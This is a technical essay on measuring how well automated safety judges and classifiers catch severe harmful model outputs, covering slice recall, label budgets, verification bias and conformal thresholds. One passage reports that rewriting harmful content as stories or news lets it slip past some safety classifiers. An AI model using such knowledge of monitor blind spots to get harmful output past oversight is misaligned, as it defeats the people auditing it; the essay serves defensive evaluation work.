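Each category is a *slice*, a subset of cases that share a property. Language, writing style and the model that produced the response can define slices too. *Worst-slice error* is the scorer's error rate on the slice where it does worst:

worst-slice error = max over slices g of P(scorer is wrong | case is in g).

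For severe failures, the error that matters is a miss, so the evaluator restricts each slice to its severe cases and takes the lowest recall:

worst-slice recall = min over slices g of P(S ≥ t | Y ≥ c, case is in g).

In the table, overall recall is 95% and worst-slice recall is 0%.

Overall recall is an average of the slices' recalls, weighted by each slice's share of the severe failures, and those shares can change. If pathogen protocols made up 30% of the next model's severe failures and the other categories kept their proportions, recall would fall to 69%. Out of 1,000 severe failures, the oracle would confirm about 686, and an evaluator who still assumed 95% recall would estimate the total at 722. If recall within each slice stays the same, overall recall can't fall below worst-slice recall, whatever the mix.

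### How pooling creates correlation

A scorer that recognises only the slice shows how much pooling can raise a rank correlation. Suppose the responses fall into k slices of equal size, and the slices do not overlap in severity. The scorer puts the slices in the right order but orders the responses within each slice at random. Two randomly chosen responses come from the same slice with probability 1/k, and the scorer gets half of those pairs wrong. In a large sample,

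tau = 1 − 2 × (1/k) × (1/2) = 1 − 1/k.

For rho, each randomly ordered slice costs the cube of its share of the cases, as it did for scorer B. The k slices together cost k × (1/k)³, so

rho = 1 − 1/k².

The last column below gives recall on the most severe 1% of responses when the evaluator flags the scorer's top 1%. These most severe responses all lie in the top slice.

| Slices | Rho | Tau | Rho within each slice | Recall, worst 1% |
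|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% |

A scorer that sorts responses into four slices can't distinguish between responses in the same slice, even with a rho of 0.94, which would satisfy almost any evaluator. If the top slice contains everything about weapons, a vague remark about explosives gets the same score as working instructions. To find 95% of the worst responses, the oracle would have to score 95% of that slice, or nearly a quarter of all responses.

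Calculating rho separately in each slice exposes this scorer's weakness, but a low value within a slice doesn't always mean that the scorer is poor, because range restriction also lowers rho. Dividing the smooth-noise scorer's cases into quarters by severity, for example, would reduce its correlation from 0.9 to 0.71 in the top quarter and 0.37 in each of the middle two. In practice, Apollo Research found that correlations differ between types of failure. Recall in each slice is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how varied the ordinary cases are.

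### Earlier work on images

Researchers studied weak slices in image classifiers before language-model judges became common. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds usually appeared against water. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. They trained other models to minimise the worst group's error, which is the highest error that any mixture of the groups could produce.

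Their method requires labelled groups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied unlabelled ones. One model detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model did worse on untreated patients, who were in more danger, but this was not visible in the overall AUC because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

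### Judges across harm categories, styles and models

Language-model judges vary in the same way. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same responses in six languages. One set of responses concerned violence, self-harm and crime, and the other gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe.

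On that question, Krippendorff's alpha for the violence set ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. For the advice set, it was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, which is no better than chance. Alpha also depended on the criterion. On the violence set, it was about 0.9 for whether the model had refused and close to zero for whether it had been culturally sensitive.

Raw agreement on whether the English advice was safe was still 74%, because most judges rated nearly all of it safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

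The study has no reference labels, so it can't show which judge was right. But when two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If the 74% agreement is an average over pairs of judges, they disagreed 26% of the time, so their average error rate on the advice was at least 13%. The same calculation gives at least 4% for the English violence set. This assumes that each question has one right answer, but Haiku's reasoning suggests that the judges partly disagreed about what "safe" means.

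Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) did have reference labels in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 responses, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each in three styles without changing its content. People who relabelled the rewritten responses agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The table shows how many of the 50 unsafe responses each judge classified as safe.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Storytelling |
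|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The paper's headline figure, a change of up to 0.24, is the rise in the HarmBench classifier's false-negative rate when the same harmful content took the form of a story. The rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, which means recall fell from 88% to 64%. Accuracy fell by only eight percentage points, partly because the classifier also raised fewer false alarms. The same classifier had 97% recall in Gao's test, so a good result on one set of responses is weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on a slice that the set leaves out.

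With 50 unsafe responses, small differences in the table mean little, and LLaMA Guard's results differ by only one response. But storytelling clearly didn't affect all judges equally, so an evaluator can't assume that a style that is hard for one judge will be hard for another. *Reliable to Expressive*, by Lim, Choi and Kim, proposes making judges less sensitive to wording by training them on many versions of a rubric, so that they don't memorise one template. An evaluator would still need to check recall in each style, since varying the rubric doesn't vary the responses.

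The model that wrote the responses can matter even more. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,534 clinical answers. The share that GPT-5.4-nano called unsafe was 54 percentage points higher than Sonnet's for answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only about 5 points higher for answers by Grok 4.3. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet called safe, while the reverse happened 15 times. If Sonnet were the oracle, GPT-5.4-nano would rarely miss an unsafe answer, but its verdicts would make Gemini look much less safe relative to Grok than it is.

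*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how well judges perform when the attack, the attacked model and the topic all vary. People labelled 6,642 responses, and the researchers compared four judges with those labels on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. For the same type of attack, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on responses from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On Llama's responses, the AUC of another judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Accuracy also differed between topics.

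StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had flagged all 6,642 responses in this study as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. After the researchers corrected attack success rates for such false alarms, the attack that had seemed most successful in one comparison proved the least successful.

However, the "coin flip" in the title describes a hard selection of cases. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the sample leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The sample also leaves out every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't measure recall over all responses. Its more widely useful finding is that on several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. Judges that agree on a slice may therefore be making the same mistakes, so the disagreement in the study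 by Vishnubhotla and colleagues gives only a lower limit on the judges' errors.

### Who chooses the slices

Worst-slice recall depends on how the evaluator divides the data into slices. In the opening example, merging pathogen protocols with self-harm would produce a slice with a recall of 80.5%. Merging pathogen protocols with violent threats instead would give 93.4%, and the worst slice would then look almost as good as the average. Someone who chose the slices after seeing the results could make nearly any scorer look acceptable.

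The evaluator should therefore fix the slices before testing, as with the severity cut, and publish the number of severe cases and misses in each. The certificate's scope is a good guide to choosing slices. If it covers weapons, weapons need their own slice, however few cases there are. Very fine slices are no solution, because each would contain too few failures. Ten harm categories, six languages and four styles give 240 slices, so 1,000 severe failures would average about four per slice.

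Checking named slices can also reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note this limit and suggest having an expert look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did. This avoids labelling every conceivable subgroup, but the expert may miss a pattern that appears in only a few cases.

### Failures that match no named slice

A failure may have a cause that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging do not always follow the attributes most readily available to developers. A safety evaluator has the same problem if the scorer fails on polite, technical answers but the dataset records only language and harm category.

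*Slice discovery* algorithms try to find such groups automatically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target as a group whose error rate exceeds the overall rate by a set margin and whose members are as similar as possible, so that people can interpret the group. A common approach is to represent each case as a list of numbers taken from a neural network, cluster cases with similar numbers, and look for a description of each cluster.

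*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) applied this approach to chest X-rays and skin lesions. Accuracy gaps were larger between clusters than between groups defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex. The most extreme cluster contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and the model classified only 5% of them correctly.

Nearly all the model's errors in that cluster were false alarms rather than misses. The cluster had so few malignant lesions that an accuracy of 5% means the model called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. The algorithm also grouped cases partly by the model's predictions, which tends to gather false alarms in one cluster when true positives are rare. A safety evaluator who wants the slice with the lowest recall should run the search on severe cases only.

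Clusters can be hard to interpret, too. *HiBug2* (2025) cites evidence that clustering often fails to produce coherent groups, and instead has a model tag each image with attributes, then forms slices from the tags. *CB-SLICE* (2026) builds slices from understandable concepts, but it needs complete and accurate concept labels, which brings back the problem of unrecorded attributes. Clustering does not need such labels, but according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), deep networks learn to ignore variation irrelevant to their task. The numbers that an algorithm clusters may therefore omit the property that the failures share.

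People can misjudge where a model fails even when they are shown a coherent slice. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of images and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. They then tested 136 of the descriptions on further images and counted one as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below average. The descriptions were correct 73% of the time with one discovery algorithm, 49% with another, and 35% when the students saw random errors. Only the difference between 73% and 35% was statistically significant.

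The number of images in a group that fitted a description did not predict whether the description correctly identified a weakness in the model. An algorithm that selects errors may pick out the failures from a kind of image that the model otherwise handles well. All three students who saw the same group gave the same description only 25% of the time. An evaluator should therefore treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis and measure recall on new severe cases that fit its description.

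A person can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm chose toxic-comment examples and an annotator labelled whether each belonged to the slice. With one set-up, a few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians, but fewer than a thousand brought little improvement for some slices defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness. Slices with a shared vocabulary seem easier to find, but dangerous answers on different technical subjects may have few words in common.

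All these methods need known errors. If the oracle never read the 30 pathogen protocols, the evaluator has no record of the misses and nothing to cluster. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a system that generates new test cases to find a model's failures and groups those failures into recurring patterns. A similar system could search for a scorer's misses, but an oracle would still have to confirm them.

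### The worst of many small samples

The more slices an evaluator examines, the worse the worst one looks, even if the scorer is equally good on all of them. Suppose its true recall is 90% in each of 20 slices and the evaluator has 20 severe cases per slice. On average the scorer misses two per slice. The chance that it misses five or more in a particular slice is 4.3%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 is

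1 − (1 − 0.043)^20 = 59%.

The evaluator would then report a worst-slice recall of 75% or less. Over many repetitions, worst-slice recall would average 76%, although no slice is worse than any other.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes this upward bias in measured gaps between groups and notes that it is largest when some groups are small. It also warns against dropping small groups, because they would then go unexamined. In the opening example, dropping them would remove the pathogen protocols.

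One can first check whether the slices differ at all. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) corrects the observed variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error. For a slice with 90% recall and 20 cases, the squared standard error is 0.9 × 0.1/20 = 0.0045. If the variance of the 20 measured recalls is also about 0.0045, chance alone can explain the differences.

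To decide whether the scorer's catch rate on a particular slice is below 90%, the evaluator can use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the accepted risk of wrongly calling any slice weak by the number of slices. A total risk of 5% over 20 slices leaves 0.25% for each. A scorer with a 90% catch rate has a 1.1% chance of missing six or more of 20 severe cases and a 0.24% chance of missing seven or more. The evaluator would therefore call a slice weak only if the scorer missed at least seven of its 20 severe cases.

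The correction makes real weaknesses harder to detect. The test would catch a slice with a true recall of 50% about 94% of the time, but one with a true recall of 70% only 39% of the time. Failing the test is therefore a serious concern, but a slice that passes may still be weak. The evaluator can retest the worst-looking slice on new severe cases without a correction, because this is a single test of a slice chosen in advance. The pathogen slice doesn't need a retest, because even with a true recall of 50%, the scorer would miss all 30 cases only about once in a billion tries.

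Certification reverses the burden of proof, because the evaluator now has to show that every slice meets the required recall. The evaluator doesn't need a Bonferroni correction if every slice must pass its own test at the 5% level. If any slice is below the required recall, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all slices pass is also at most 5%.

Good scorers may fail too. To support a claim of at least 86% recall in every slice, the scorer must find all 20 severe cases in each. A scorer with a true recall of 99% would do this in every slice only about 2% of the time. If the evaluator claimed only 70% recall, the scorer could miss up to two cases per slice, and the same scorer would pass 98% of the time. A stronger claim about the worst slice requires a larger number of severe cases in every slice, including the rarest.

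## How many oracle labels it takes to measure misses

Suppose a scorer flags all 20 severe failures in a validation set. Its measured recall is 100%, but a scorer that misses one severe failure in ten would do the same 12% of the time. An evaluator needs more severe failures to support a stronger claim about recall, and the oracle may have to label very many responses to find them.

### What a test with no misses shows

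Let μ be the scorer's true miss rate, which is one minus its recall. If the k severe cases in the test are independent draws from the severe cases in deployment, the scorer catches all of them with probability (1 − μ)^k. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of μ at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − μ)^k = 0.05, so μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If the oracle labels random responses, it needs k/π labels on average to find k severe cases, where π is the base rate.

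| Severe cases, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate | Labels at a base rate of 0.5% | Labels at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 11,800 | 590,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 59,800 | 2,990,000 |

At the $0.51 per record that Setia and colleagues paid, 590,000 labels would cost about $300,000.

For larger k the limit is close to 3/k, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Drug regulators also rely on this rule, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, companies put the upper limit on a side effect's risk at 3/n if none of the n patients in a trial suffers it.

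Even a scorer with a true recall of 99% catches all 59 severe cases only 55% of the time. If it misses one, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 5% to 7.8%, and a 5% limit with one miss requires 93 severe cases. The 7.8% and the 93 come from the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which extends the same reasoning to any number of misses.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use this bound to certify judges that block attacks on a language model. They generate a pool of system prompts for the judge, keep those whose upper limit on the missed-attack rate is below a target, and choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests. With many prompts in the pool, one could pass by luck, so they apply the Bonferroni correction. With 20 prompts and a total risk of 5%, a prompt has to catch 117 attacks without a miss to support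 a limit of 5%, compared with 59 without the correction.

Jawad and colleagues report that the chosen prompts stayed within the target on held-out tests from four datasets. But the held-out attacks came from the same datasets used for certification, and the guarantee assumes that attacks in deployment do too.

### Why labels on flagged cases cannot reveal recall

An evaluator can measure a scorer's misses only if the oracle also reads cases the scorer did not flag. Severe failures are far more common among flagged cases, so reading only those would find more of them on a small budget. But every severe failure found this way would be one the scorer had flagged, so measured recall would be 100% for any scorer.

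Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, because doctors mostly verify a diagnosis in patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
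| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Dividing the cancers found in each group by the fraction biopsied gives about 67 cancers among all patients with abnormal scans and 50 among all those with normal scans, so the corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

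The correction is right on average, but it depends heavily on a few cases. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because the doctors had found no missed cases. Finding one would have reduced it to 70%.

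If the oracle labels no unflagged cases, no correction is possible. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing a situation where none of the unflagged cases is severe with one where all of them are. The flagged cases and their labels are identical in both, so any method that uses only those labels gives the same answer in both, even with unlimited unlabelled data. To be valid in the second situation, a method must therefore always allow for the possibility that every unflagged case is a severe one the scorer missed.

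### A million transcripts and 7,000 labels

Suppose a scorer flags 2,000 of a million transcripts. The oracle labels all 2,000, and 80 are severe. It then labels a random sample of 5,000 from the 998,000 unflagged transcripts, and none are severe.

The best single estimate of recall is 100%, but the evidence for it is weak. By the rule of three, up to 3/5,000 of the unflagged transcripts could be severe, which is about 599. (The exact calculation for sampling without replacement gives 596.) The evaluator can therefore claim only that recall is at least

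80 / (80 + 599) = 12%.

This result is more useful as a limit on the number of severe failures. With 95% confidence, the million transcripts contain fewer than 680. The 7,000 labels are therefore enough for a certificate that allows 1,000 per million, even without a good estimate of recall, but they are far too few for one that allows only 100.

Stronger claims about recall quickly become expensive, even if the oracle never finds a miss:

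| Recall to be shown | Missed cases it allows | Unflagged transcripts to read, none severe |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 596 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 80 | 36,000 |
| 80% | 20 | 133,000 |
| 90% | 8 | 283,000 |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that choosing each transcript based on the previous labels can reduce the number of labels only so far. If an audit must wrongly pass a scorer with m or more misses at most 5% of the time, wherever those misses are, and must pass a scorer with no misses at least 95% of the time, it has to read at least 0.9 × N/m unflagged transcripts on average, where N is the total number of unflagged transcripts. To show 90% recall in the example, the audit must rule out nine or more misses, which takes at least about 100,000 labels on average. The random sample of 283,000 is less than three times that minimum. To use fewer labels than the minimum, an evaluator has to assume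 something about where the misses are.

The calculation also requires the evaluator to fix the scorer and the sampling plan before seeing the labels. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes how lawyers can violate this requirement when searching documents for a court case. They sample the unread documents and stop if none is relevant. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data, continue the search and test again. Suppose a safety evaluator did this, and retraining never reduced the number of missed cases below 596. Each sample of 5,000 would have a 5% chance of containing no missed cases, so the scorer would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

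### Sampling where misses are likely

An evaluator might reasonably assume that most missed cases scored just below the alarm threshold, and sample more heavily there. The evaluator then reweights the results, as in importance sampling of model outputs, so that each labelled case counts for the number of cases it represents. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends a version of this method for measuring recall in content moderation. It notes that sorting the cases with a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, since people still decide which cases are violations.

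*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a classifier with 95% recall. Drawing 60 cases from each of ten groups, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of the recall estimates over 1,000 repetitions from 0.034 to 0.014.

However, this method has trouble with severe failures that the scorer rates as harmless. Suppose the evaluator divides the same 5,000 labels differently, with 4,000 for the 20,000 unflagged transcripts nearest the threshold and 1,000 for the other 978,000. The oracle finds eight severe cases in the first group and none in the second. Each of the eight represents five transcripts, so the scorer missed an estimated 40 severe cases and its recall is about 80/120, or 67%.

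But the only evidence about 978,000 transcripts is now a sample of 1,000. The oracle found no severe cases in that sample, but the 978,000 could still contain more than 2,900. That limit is about five times as high as it would be if the labels were spread evenly. If the oracle had found one severe case in the sample, it would have counted as 978 in the estimate, and estimated recall would have dropped from 67% to 7%. The estimate is unbiased, but only because the few samples that give very low estimates balance the many that give estimates that are too high.

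The ideal plan would sample only the cases that the scorer got wrong, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that this requires already having the labels. An evaluator can approximate this plan with a second scorer that detects harms the first one misses. The evaluator runs both scorers on every case and samples heavily from those that only the second rates as dangerous.

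This works only if the two scorers tend to miss different failures, and choosing models from different companies may not ensure that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. A scorer with access to different evidence, like Setia and colleagues' judge that inspected files and accounts, is a safer choice.

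### Planting severe cases

To avoid searching for severe cases, an evaluator can have people or a model write 59 dangerous transcripts and mix them with ordinary ones. If the scorer flags all 59, its miss rate on transcripts of this kind is at most 5%. This costs a tiny fraction of what 590,000 labels would.

The limit doesn't carry over to natural failures unless they resemble the planted ones. If only half of them do, and the evaluator knows nothing about the rest, the test shows an overall recall of at least 47.5%. Planted cases can also be easier to spot if particular words give them away, as in GPT-4o's training examples for probes. A planted case the scorer misses is more informative than one it catches, because a miss on a realistic transcript shows a real weakness.

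Rewriting a few real severe failures keeps the test closer to deployment, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari include audits of this kind, with independently generated variants of relevant items. But rewrites of the same failure are not independent tests of recall. If an evaluator made 60 transcripts from six failures, and the scorer always treated all versions of a failure alike, catching all 60 would provide no more evidence than catching six severe cases. The upper limit on the miss rate would then be 39% instead of 5%.

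### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* starts from the miss rate that the evaluator is willing to accept and finds an alarm threshold that meets it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any measure of error that never increases as a system becomes more cautious. The miss rate qualifies, since lowering the alarm threshold never causes a new miss. To keep it at or below α, the evaluator would:

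1. Collect n severe cases and run the scorer on them.
2. For each possible threshold, count the misses M.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (M + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next severe case as a miss. With 59 severe cases and α at 5%, the threshold can miss at most two of them and still meet the condition. With fewer than 19 cases, even zero misses does not meet it. If α is 1%, the minimum is 99 cases.

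These numbers are much smaller than the 59 and 299 in the first table because the guarantee is weaker: it holds on average over all the sets of severe cases the evaluator might have collected, not for the set they have. With 19 severe cases and continuous scores, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. Such thresholds miss 5% of severe cases on average, but about 14% of them miss more than a tenth. The variation shrinks with more data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images of the gut to limit the share of each polyp that a model missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

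The method also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the labelled severe cases and the next one were equally likely to come in any order. Red-team attacks are not exchangeable with ordinary users' requests, nor are last year's failures with those of a new model. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops a version for data that violate this assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee may be of little use. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that if a model's error rate is above the target, no method applied afterwards can meet the target unless the model often declines to answer. A scorer with a blind spot has a similar problem. In the mixture model with a tenth of severe cases hidden, meeting the limit means flagging about half of all cases.

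The evaluator must also choose the right rate to control. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone and limits harmful actions as a share of *all* actions, for example to 1%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an agent that carries out every action already meets this limit. The method could therefore choose a threshold that blocks nothing, which would satisfy the guarantee with zero recall.

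### What it costs to keep trusting a scorer

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) works out how many oracle labels such checks need in a different field, the search for good designs. There, a cheap model scores many candidates, such as neural network architectures, and researchers want to know whether they can trust the top-scoring one without running the real experiment.

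Testing random candidates is an inefficient way to measure how often the model's pick is a failure. Suppose the model badly overrates 1% of candidates and picks the highest-scoring of 100. If the overrated ones always get the highest scores, its pick is one of them 63% of the time. In that case, to show from a random sample that the picks fail at most 1% of the time, the evaluator would have to show that the model overrates at most one candidate in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 experiments with no failures. Repeating the whole selection and testing only the picks takes about 300 experiments with no failures.

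In one of Ma and Zhao's tests, two models of the same type each overrated about 25% of random candidates. When they chose from 1,000 candidates, one model never overrated its picks and the other always did.

Checking only the scorer's top picks is enough for some safety uses. Suppose a developer generates 100 responses to each prompt and shows users the one that the scorer rates safest. If the oracle reads a random sample of about 300 of these chosen responses and finds none severe, the developer can be about 95% confident that at most 1% of what users see is severe. But if the scorer is used to flag dangerous transcripts, its top picks are the transcripts it flagged, and checking only those doesn't show how many dangerous ones it missed.

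Ma and Zhao also argue that a successful check expires when someone retrains the model or the candidates change. In their tests, each check took 120 experiments, and so did each renewal after they changed the objective. All 24 renewed guarantees held. Replacing the judge or testing a new version of the monitored model would also require new oracle labels, which the evaluator should plan for from the start.

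The number of experiments needed depended most on the strength of the guarantee. Guaranteeing that the chosen design was about as good as the model predicted took about 250 experiments, while guaranteeing that it was close to the best available took at least 5,990.

### When the oracle is wrong

All these calculations treat the oracle's labels as correct. When they are not, the evaluator may blame the scorer for the oracle's mistakes or fail to notice mistakes that both make.

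Random inconsistency in the oracle's grades limits how low a miss rate an evaluator can measure. A scorer that matched GPT-5 as well as GPT-5 matched itself, missing 4% of severe cases, would appear to miss at least one of 59 severe cases 91% of the time, and so fail a test that allows no misses. Having the oracle grade each severe case several times and using the majority verdict reduces this problem, but does not correct errors that the oracle makes every time.

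False positives do more damage when severe failures are rare. Suppose 100 of a million responses are severe, and the oracle recognises all 100 but also wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless ones as severe. It then reports about 1,100 severe cases, of which 1,000 are harmless. The measured recall of a scorer depends mostly on what it does with those 1,000:

| Scorer | True severe cases flagged | Oracle's false positives flagged | Measured recall | True recall |
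|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with errors unlike the oracle's | 90 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| Bad, with errors like the oracle's | 0 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 | 82% | 0% |

An evaluator who trusted these labels would choose the scorer that misses every severe case.

The same error rate would also ruin the estimate in the example of a million transcripts. Among 5,000 harmless transcripts, the oracle would wrongly label about five as severe, and scaling these up would add about 1,000 false misses to the estimate. A human expert can fix this with little work by re-reading the few unflagged transcripts that the oracle labels as severe, along with the flagged ones it confirms.

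Oracle labels can't reveal severe cases that the oracle itself marks as harmless. Suppose there are 1,000 severe cases, and the scorer and the oracle each miss 200. If their errors are independent, the oracle flags 800 cases and the scorer catches about 640 of those, so measured recall is 80%, which matches the scorer's true recall. If both miss the *same* 200, the scorer catches all 800 that the oracle flags, so measured recall is 100% even though true recall is still 80%. More labels from the same oracle would not correct this error.

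Language models often share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found this with Jev and with a second cheap classifier, Perplexity's Decider. The language-model judges repeated Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time, and the vendors' more expensive models repeated the errors of both classifiers too. These judges graded essays, dialogues and answers against rubrics, so the rates may be different for severe harm. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, so buying a stronger model is not a reliable way to get an independent oracle.

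An evaluator who knows that the oracle recognises at least a certain share of severe cases can adjust the limit for the oracle's misses. If that share is 80% and the oracle has no false positives, the limit of about 600 missed cases in the million transcripts rises to about 750. But the 80% has to hold for the *unflagged* severe cases. An oracle could recognise 95% of all severe failures but almost none of those the scorer missed, if both miss the same kind of harm. To check this, the evaluator needs severe failures that neither of them found, for example from user reports, incident investigations or a program that reads the logs.
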